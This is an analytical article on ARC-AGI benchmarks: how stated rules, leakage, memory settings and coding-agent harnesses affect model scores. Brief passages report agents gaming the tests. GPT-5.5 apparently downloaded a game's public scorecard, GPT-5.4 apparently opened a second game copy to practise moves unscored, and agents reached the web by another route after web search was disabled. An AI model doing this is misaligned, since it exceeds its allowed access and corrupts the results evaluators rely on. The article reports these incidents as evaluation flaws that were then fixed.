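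The method may miss many shortcuts, because a rule like Claude's has little in common with a program that picks the middle cell. ConceptARC's simple puzzles may also allow more alternative rules. The two studies therefore leave a wide range for how often a verifier would accept a wrong rule. In a working loop, wrong rules that the verifier accepts should make up a larger share of the remaining errors than in either study, because the verifier removes the errors it can detect.

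Loop designers can make the test stricter, for example by swapping the colours in both the inputs and outputs of the examples and running the program again. Claude's rule fails when 1 4 7 becomes 7 1 4. But this test would also reject correct programs for puzzles in which a particular colour matters, and it wouldn't catch shortcuts that don't depend on colour numbers. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, for instance, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the least of its surrounding box.

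The program search by Favole and colleagues includes a different test. If a colour appears in only one example's input, the search temporarily removes any instruction that mentions that colour. It penalises a program that then fails an example, because the program may be treating that example as a special case. Among the remaining programs, the search prefers the simplest.

That preference for short code could pick the wrong rule. LeGris and colleagues found that the programs behind wrong answers tended to be shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for their method's own bias towards short programs. But most of the wrong programs would fail an example and be ruled out before their length mattered, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

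### Can we trust the stated rules?

The models wrote a rule with each grid, but they may have found the grid in some other way. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched its grid, and for text puzzles with Python it did in 92% to 98% of cases. A match is weaker evidence that the model used its stated rule when the grid is correct than when it is incorrect, because an intended and an unintended rule can both lead to the correct grid. If a model must submit a program, as in the experiment by Chakravorty and colleagues, the program shows the rule that produced the answer.

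The labels for individual puzzles also varied between runs. On 48 test inputs that each model attempted three times without Python, the rule got the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases, though the overall shares were more stable.

Leakage is also possible, because the puzzles had been public for about two years when o3 came out. A model that had memorized an answer grid could have made up a rule to go with it.

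In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and tested eight open models without Python. The models averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on 1,600 new ones. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 45%. They judge the new puzzles to be no harder, which would suggest that the models had seen the originals in training. But the new puzzles also look different, which could explain some of the drop. Qwen3.5-27B's score on counting fell from 91% to 33%, and the new counting puzzles draw the count over the input grid, while the originals draw it as separate bars.

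Each new puzzle has ten test inputs, which makes it harder to succeed with a shortcut. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Some of the failures may be slips in applying a correct rule. Having the model write one program for all ten inputs would remove such slips, and the remaining failures would show how often the rule or its code was wrong.

### Newer models that write their rule as a program

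Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on newer models, with the models stating their rules and working both with and without Python. The closest work is the definition test in *PotARCin*, in which a model writes its rule as a program. The test then runs the program on the examples, the test input and roughly 300 other inputs. *PotARCin* also includes 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen.

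| Model | Grid, ARC-AGI-1 | Program, ARC-AGI-1 | Grid, P-ARC | Program, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 64% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 17% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 24% | 6% |

Four of the five models produced a correct grid more often than a correct program on ARC-AGI-1, and all five did on P-ARC. Programs should score lower, because a program has to work on hundreds of inputs, while a grid has to be right for only one. Crashes explain little of the difference, because about 85% of the failed programs ran and returned a wrong grid. The study doesn't report how many of those programs would have passed a check on the examples alone.

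A further test gives direct evidence that a program can solve a whole puzzle but follow a different rule from the reference program. The models saw an output grid and had to find an input that produces it. In 639 cases, GPT-5.4 had written a program that solved all the examples and the test input. In 52 of these, that program turned GPT-5.4's proposed input into the required output, but the reference program did not. Some of the proposed inputs may have been unlike anything in the examples, in which case the puzzle gives no basis for preferring either rule.

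## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with and without retained reasoning

Companies can generate as many ARC-like grid puzzles as they want, so scores on those puzzles don't show how much a model owes to practice. ARC Prize designed the games of ARC-AGI-3 to make such practice less useful. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs. They also kept most of the games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one.

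The player sees a grid in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A language model's prompt states only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. In March 2026 the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the harness retained between moves. Neither run gave it a tool for running code, so one part of a harness can change scores this much without the others.

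### How forgetting lowers the score

The human baseline in Relative Human Action Efficiency is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. The formula squares the ratio of that baseline to the agent's actions, so extra actions lower the score sharply. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% on that level.

| Agent's actions | Score for the level |
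|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, since it could earn almost nothing after that.

In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, in order. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

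An agent that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it can therefore win the game and still lose most of the points. An agent that was slower than people can also triple its score without completing any more levels, if it uses 42% fewer actions on every level.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing history

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company's researchers looked at the runs and found that the official harness limited the model's memory in two ways.

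The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

Under that limit, the history can hold at most 42 frames at one character per cell, since each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so even a model that played as efficiently would no longer have the level's first frames in its history by the time it finished.

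OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions. The other, called *compaction*, summarises old parts of the history instead of deleting them.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on these games. People fall short of 100% because some give up before the last level and others need more actions than the baseline.

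Sol also wrote only a sixth as many output tokens with the new settings, so extra computation can't explain the gain, though it could explain the gains in most of the ARC-AGI-2 experiments.

Some of the gain may come from completing the same levels in fewer actions, but not all of it. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's scores don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction.

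The result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 runs by two models that had scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed what an action did without working out how to use it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and two moves later saw that another key dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. ARC Prize attributed such failures to the models' weak understanding of the games. Since the official harness had made Sol look much less capable than it was, some of GPT-5.5's failures may also have come from lost reasoning.

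The Sol experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about leakage. OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and the games were public, with solutions already online. ARC Prize had released a program that wins all 25 by replaying human moves.

### GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 avoids both problems. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses each company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort.

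| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

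The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each column. At equal effort, the scores differ by 36 to 80 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. But with 55 games, chance is very unlikely to produce a difference of 36 points, let alone six large differences in the same direction.

How much Astra reasons strongly affects its score in the Standard harness but barely affects it in the Provider Adapter, where scores so close to 100% would hide most of any effect. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

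In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes, so the model has less useful information to work from later.

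The Provider Adapter runs were also 34% to 60% cheaper at every effort level. A model that isn't making progress keeps playing until it reaches the action limit, and each extra turn costs money. In runs where both harnesses solved the game, including runs on public games, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Still, the best run cost about $342 per game, while human testers earned roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

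At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games they could eventually solve.

### Was there a code tool?

The published settings show no code tool in either harness. *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes ARC Prize's testing software, which reads a model's reply only for its next game action. ARC Prize enables no tools by default, as on the grid puzzles. OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its harness changed two settings and that neither specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI could still be running a tool behind its interface, but the results can be explained without one.

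The difference between the two harnesses therefore comes from memory and is not a loop gain, although a code loop usually includes memory along with the interpreter and the verifier. Better checking can't explain the difference, because the games gave the same feedback in both conditions, and neither can extra computation, because the adapter used less. Elicitation is the most plausible explanation, because Astra could evidently play the games and the Standard harness prevented it from using what it had worked out.

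Training probably also affects how much the score drops. As with MiniMax's M2, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. The drop might be much smaller for a model trained to keep everything important in its visible replies.

This makes results from any code harness on ARC-AGI-3 harder to interpret. A model can store what it has learned in files and variables, so adding a Python session to the Standard harness improves the model's memory as well as letting it run code. Isolating the effect of running code requires a comparison with a harness that already retains the model's reasoning.

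### What leakage can and can't explain

Astra had the same weights and played the same unpublished games in both harnesses, so leaked games alone can't explain why its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

For the grid puzzles, leaked solution programs were an exception to this argument. The closest equivalent for the games would be a memorised list of winning moves, but Astra could follow such a list in either harness, or copy it into its notes. A model that already knew how to win would also have less need to remember what it discovered during play, so a leak should shrink the difference between the harnesses. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, which makes it especially unlikely that it had memorised most of the games.

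Leakage and class exposure could still explain part of the rise from one model to the next, because each new model has different weights and different training data. These are scores with the Standard harness on the semi-private games:

| | March 2026 | Spring | July | September | Reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0.2% | GPT-5.5: 0.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
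| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Opus 4.7: 0.2% | Opus 5: 30.2% | | Fable 5.2: 81.2% |

OpenAI's launch page made Astra's improvement look larger by listing its 99.9% from the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW notes that the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the adapter used for Astra.

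| Semi-private games | Standard | With retained reasoning and compaction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) | about 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Difference | 55 | about 70 | |

The new model thus added more points than the better memory did, with either harness. Sol gained 25 points on the public games and about 22 on the unpublished, semi-private ones. This rough comparison gives no sign that leaked public solutions inflated the gain. But OpenAI may have based its estimate on the public result, in which case the agreement is weak evidence.

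Training on similar games is the more serious possibility. ARC Prize warned in *ARC-AGI-3* that a company could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them, as with grid puzzles. Astra beat the benchmark in six months. Chollet had said it would last about a year, depending on how much it was "explicitly targeted", according to another commenter in the Hacker News discussion.

Anthropic did not explain why Opus 5 did so much better than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible factors, but more general training could have had the same effect, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of targeted training.

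Familiarity with games doesn't seem to be enough. In its spring analysis, ARC Prize found that models often mistook the new games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Breakout and Sokoban, then wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and scored zero. Useful practice would have to teach a model to explore a game without assuming it knows the rules. It would be hard to call the result overfitting if training on lookalike games taught that skill and the skill also worked on quite different tasks, but if it worked only on 64-by-64 grids with five keys, the score would overstate the model's ability to adapt.

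The competition provides some evidence that high scores don't require leaked games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track, which uses the private set, with 72.56%. But developers design their entries for this benchmark, and the entries can still benefit from lookalike games.

Practice could contribute to the difference between the two harnesses. A model that has learned good strategies for exploring such games will form more ideas worth remembering, so deleting them hurts its performance more. If it practiced with retained reasoning, it will also be more used to that condition. The Astra test rules out item leakage as the sole cause of the difference, but it can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of training that taught the model how to use it.

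### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how models handle a task nobody has specially prepared them for. Developers can write much of their own problem-solving into a harness, and in early tests, harnesses built around a few public games could fail completely on others. Using a single minimal harness avoids this and tests every company's models in the same way. The harness also supplies all the information needed to win, as long as the model writes down what matters. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

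Astra's notes show that this is possible to some extent. Astra invented a shorthand to record positions, rules and plans, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model plays and how well it writes notes to itself.

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use a model. Its models retain their reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and any developer can switch on the same settings. OpenAI also says it has previously traced surprisingly low benchmark scores to test software that deleted reasoning. On this view, the Standard harness tests a model under conditions that OpenAI neither trained it for nor recommends.

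Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings open to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

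The choice of harness affects how models compare. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% against GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness, but 97.5% against 100% with the companies' own adapters. Much of the 20-point gap with the Standard harness seems to reflect how well each model performs with only its notes. Using the same harness for every model is not quite a neutral test if some models rely more than others on the reasoning it deletes.

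Comparison with the human testers also weakens the case for treating the Standard score as the main one. The testers had no code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. In that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, and the 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do in these games. The adapter's main drawback is that outsiders can't read the reasoning it carries forward, whereas they can read the notes in the Standard harness.

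## Coding agents on the ARC-AGI-3 public games, part by part

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on unpublished games without a tool for running code. Other developers have come just as close to a perfect score with weaker models by giving them a shell, files and Python, but only on the 25 public games. On Hacker News, westurner quotes the announcement of one such system, Schema, which scored 99% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. NVIDIA reports that AVO, an agent it first built to speed up code for graphics processors, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 99.95% with an open-source toolkit for building ordinary software agents.

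### The 30% comes from other games

NVIDIA and Strands both present their results alongside Opus 5's official score of about 30%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the exact score as 30.16%, tested only at high reasoning effort. ARC Prize measures official scores on the 55 semi-private games, so the 70-point difference between 30% and 100% reflects different games as well as a different harness, and possibly a different effort level. NVIDIA claims in its subtitle that AVO raises Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but warns in the text below not to treat the difference as AVO's contribution.

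Better memory could explain some of the difference, even on the same games. Better memory alone raised Astra's score by 36 to 80 points, and AVO and the Strands agent both store what they have learned between moves.

Schema also replays low-scoring games and keeps the better score, which can raise its average without any improvement in play. Opus 4.8 plays every game first, and Fable 5 replays any game where Opus scores below 80. The resulting 99% is therefore a combined score and doesn't measure either model alone. The GPT-5.6 Sol result follows the same rule, with the second run at maximum effort. If a run of some game is equally likely to score 100 or 40, one run averages 70, but replaying once after a 40 and keeping the better score raises the average to 85.

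### Are the public games easier or harder?

ARC Prize's April 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, called the public games easier than the private ones, but its November 2026 testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. Neither document explains the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April description. But Sol came out after the public games did, so leaked solutions could also have raised its public score.

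The comparison with 30% makes the agents look better than they are if the public games are easier, and worse if they are harder. This uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. Even if Opus 5's official-style score on the public games differed from 30% by the full 15 points the policy allows for, AVO would still have added at least 55 points.

### How the Strands agent learns a game

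*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes the loop behind the Strands result and six other runs. The harness writes every action and every board to a log file. The model receives only the file's location, so it must write a script even to see the board. It then saves a list of moves, the harness plays them, and a new call to the model begins, with nothing carried over from earlier calls except what they left in files.

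| Model | Runs | Scores | Levels completed, of 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.87%, 98.33%, 99.95% | 179, 181, 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46.82% | 116 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 6.78%, 6.84%, 8.39% | 36, 34, 42 |

The published 99.95% is the best of three Opus 5 runs, although the other two are close. It came from the run in which the researchers had removed hints from the prompt, so Opus 5 did not depend on those hints. The runs differ in their prompts and in how many moves the model may plan at once, so small differences in score are meaningless. With the loop, Opus 5 scored nearly 100% and a small Qwen model scored below 9%. Both had a log and an interpreter, so those tools can't account for most of Opus 5's score.

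Opus 5's files also show how it revised its ideas. In one game, a control works in mirror image, and its direction reverses from one level to the next. All three Opus 5 runs wrongly assumed the old direction on level 5. Two of them then rewrote the script to make the direction an input, and on level 6 they tried both values and found the right one within a few moves. The third kept a fixed value, corrected it, and was wrong again on the next level.

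In another game, the model first treated its player as occupying two cells, then wrongly changed this to one, and went back to two 80 moves later. A model that had memorised the winning moves would be unlikely to make such mistakes. The model could still have remembered the general idea of a game, and it may have explored less in games it won quickly.

Across the seven runs, the models abandoned 74% of their scripts once a level ended, neither reusing nor rewriting them. When they did rewrite a script, they tended to keep the rules of the game and remove the old level's layout. They only added to their written notes, so false claims stayed there next to the corrections. They could check which claim was right in the full log.

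### Rodionov's four versions of one agent

These systems differ from each other in too many ways to reveal which part of a harness matters. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a single agent instead. All four run OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a Linux workspace with a shell and Python, and the same conversation normally continues through a whole game. A small controller sends prompts and restarts lost levels. The versions build on each other:

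1. The *text* version has to keep a written description of how the game works. It can still write short scripts when it wants to.
2. The *executable* version must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and code that uses the simulation to plan moves.
3. The *simplification* version gets extra prompts between turns, telling it to replace special cases with shared rules.
4. The *replay-checking* version also gets templates for the simulator and programs that test it.

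The main test program replays every recorded attempt through the simulator. After each move, it compares the predicted 64-by-64 grid with the actual grid, and a single wrong cell counts as a mismatch. The program therefore acts as a verifier, although the game supplies no examples. Like the verifiers for grid puzzles, it can pass a simulator that fits everything seen so far but is wrong about the next level.

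Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at high and extra high reasoning effort. Each of the 16 combinations played all 25 public games once, starting every game with an empty workspace.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Replay checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
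| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of model affected scores most. Averaged over the four versions, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 24 points, and raising the effort added 14. Going from the text version to the full replay-checking version added 7 points on average.

The version with replay checking scored highest in every row. If the four versions were equally good, a version picked in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so its consistency is better evidence than any single margin. Two of its leads over the simplification version are under 2 points, and one game can change an average by that much. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the replay-checking version got stuck in one game and scored 4.8% on it, though it scored 100% and 86% on the same game in two other settings. A perfect score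 on that game would have raised its average by almost 4 points.

Requiring agents to maintain a simulator didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-5.5's score by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra high. The text version could run code too, so these drops aren't evidence that code was useless. GPT-5.5 apparently did at least as well when it decided for itself what to program, which fits Chakravorty and colleagues' advice against elaborate harnesses.

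Replay checking also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version, by Rodionov's count, which weights tokens by their relative price. With GPT-5.5, more reasoning effort was a better use of a fixed budget than replay checking. Switching the text version from high to extra high effort used only 8% more tokens and added 14 points. It then scored 7 points above replay checking at high effort, with a third of the tokens.

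The checking itself also may not have produced the gain. The fourth version adds templates, a fixed simulator structure and several helper programs along with the replay test, and the controller never forces the agent to run the test. Rodionov therefore credits the gain to all of these additions together. Every version uses code, so the study can show which requirements help a coding agent but not how much running code in a loop raises scores.

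### GPT-5.6 Sol completes every level

Rodionov later ran the text and replay-checking versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, after updating Codex and some of the controller.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Score | Levels unsolved | Total actions | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | | 32 million |
| Replay checking, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Text, max | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
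| Replay checking, max | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

The human baseline for all the levels totals 17,135 actions, and even the text version at maximum effort needed 41% fewer. At that effort, the agent could finish the games without a simulator, simplification prompts or replay checks, though these still saved actions. At extra high effort, it finished the games with them but left five levels unsolved without them.

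Rodionov warns that Sol was released after the games and may have been trained on them, and therefore claims only that the agent has saturated the public set.

### Looking up a game, remembering it or recognising it

A coding agent can use leaks that a model without tools cannot. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier harness that was meant to hide the games' names but exposed them through the server's interface and the list of running programs. The agent also had internet access. In one run, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a public scorecard or related material for the game it was playing. In another, GPT-5.4 appears to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score.

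Rodionov discarded the results from that harness. The new harness removes the names and every mention of ARC, blocks general internet access and prevents a second game from starting. These changes also give the model fewer cues for recalling what it may have read about a public game. But the screen looks the same, so a model could still recognise a game from its appearance or how it responds to the first few moves.

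Memorised source code is a particular risk because ARC Prize publishes the public games as open-source software. A model that remembered part of a game's code could rebuild the simulator, run it and plan a perfect route. This would raise the model's score when it can run code far more than its score when it can't, as leaked solution programs would for grid puzzles. Rodionov has released the simulators that the agents wrote, so anyone could search the earliest drafts for rules that the agents had not yet seen in play.

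*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) shows how much game-specific knowledge can raise scores. In Bedi's system, agents reuse notes from earlier runs, including notes written by other models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after it received manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them, which is a deliberate and open form of leakage.

Leakage can't explain all of GPT-5.4's score, because the model was already out when ARC Prize released the benchmark. It scored 53.7% in Rodionov's replay-checking version at extra high effort. ARC Prize had used six games in a 2025 preview. Even if all six were among the 25 and GPT-5.4 had memorised them perfectly, they would account for at most 24 of the 53.7 points. The rest must come from games that it could hardly have seen in training.

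The results with Opus 5 and Sol have no comparable safeguard. There is also some sign that Opus 5 was trained on similar games. It clearly leads Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

### What the harness designer knows

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games when the model has none, because its builder has watched them being played. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as a form of overfitting and describes a test of it. ARC Prize hired researchers, who could see only the games LS20, FT09 and VC33, to build general harnesses, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

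ARC Prize's paper concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't support this well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games, and the harness transferred almost perfectly to one of them and not at all to the other.

ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a coding agent by the Duke team with a self-reported public score of 50.2%, dated March 2026. If this is the same harness, and if it scored 100% on all three games its designers had seen, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22. Opus 4.6's official score at the time was 0.5%, but on different games. The harness seems to have transferred to many unseen games, though very unevenly.

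GPT-5.6 Sol later completed BP35 at maximum effort in both versions that Rodionov tested, including the one with only a text description. The earlier score of zero may therefore reflect the limits of Opus 4.6 as much as those of the harness, unless Sol had learned about the game in training.

Designers can tune a harness to a set of games without putting any information about those games into it. In one discarded run, Rodionov saw the agent spend 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. He then restored a prompt, used in his first agent, that tells a struggling model to look for evidence it has missed and try a different plan. The replay-checking version's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, though a faster game client and chance may have contributed. The prompt would be sensible advice in any game, but Rodionov chose it after seeing failures on these 25 games and measured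 its effect on the same set. Only tests on new games could show how much of the improvement is general.

### One agent on three benchmarks

The best way to find out whether a harness is fitted to ARC is to test it on other tasks. Rodionov (2026) did this in October with a simpler Codex agent, in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. He used the same code, prompts and tools on ARC-AGI-3, the text labyrinths of AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks.

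Rodionov then changed one instruction, so that instead of working until it had finished, the agent had to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody answered the reports, and the controller only reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue. Two other agents were specific to ARC-AGI-3. One added a script that restarts lost levels. The other, an updated form of the text version from July, also sorts observations by level and attempt and requires a written description of the game.

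| ARC-AGI-3 public games | General agent | With "stop and report" | Plus scripted restarts | ARC-specific agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Each figure averages two or three full runs. The new instruction helped in every row. Rodionov developed it on ARC-AGI-3, but it also raised the AGI Maze score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5 points. On Terminal-Bench, where Sol scored between 84% and 87%, it made little difference. So at least one improvement found on the public games was not specific to them.

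The ARC-specific agent still scored 7 to 19 points higher than the improved general one, though it received no extra facts about the games. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart a level, and it could sort its observations and write descriptions. Having a script do the restarting recovered between a third and three fifths of the difference. The difference looks like elicitation, since the models had the information and the tools but did not use them well unprompted. Extra computation could also explain it, because the ARC-specific agent used about 1.5 to 4.5 times as many tokens, depending on the row.

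The specialised harness recovered 28% of the points the general agent missed in the first row and 76% in the last, where the model is stronger. Its advantage still fell from 18 points to 7 because the general agent had fewer points left to gain, so the drop doesn't show that stronger models need the harness less.

For the October runs, Rodionov switched off Codex's web search, but the agents could still reach the web through another set of tools. They tried to do so in 15 of 8,424 task runs, spread across five full runs of the benchmark. Rodionov excluded all five, whether or not the searches had found anything.

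Together with OpenAI's own tests, these results give a rough idea of what each layer of a harness adds for one model on the same 25 games.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| General Codex agent with shell and Python | 71–90% |
| ARC-specific text version | 92–98% |
| Replay-checking version | 99% |

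The step from 38% to at least 71% is the closest thing to a measure of the code-running loop's gain on these games, because Codex also retains reasoning and uses compaction, but other differences could also have affected the scores. The runs may differ in reasoning effort, and Rodionov's agents could see the games as pictures as well as text. They could also take up to 1,500 actions on a level, usually more than ARC Prize's cutoff allows, so an agent that was very slow on one level could still score on later ones. Rerunning the general agent without its shell, under the same limits, would separate the effect of code from these differences, but nobody seems to have published that test.
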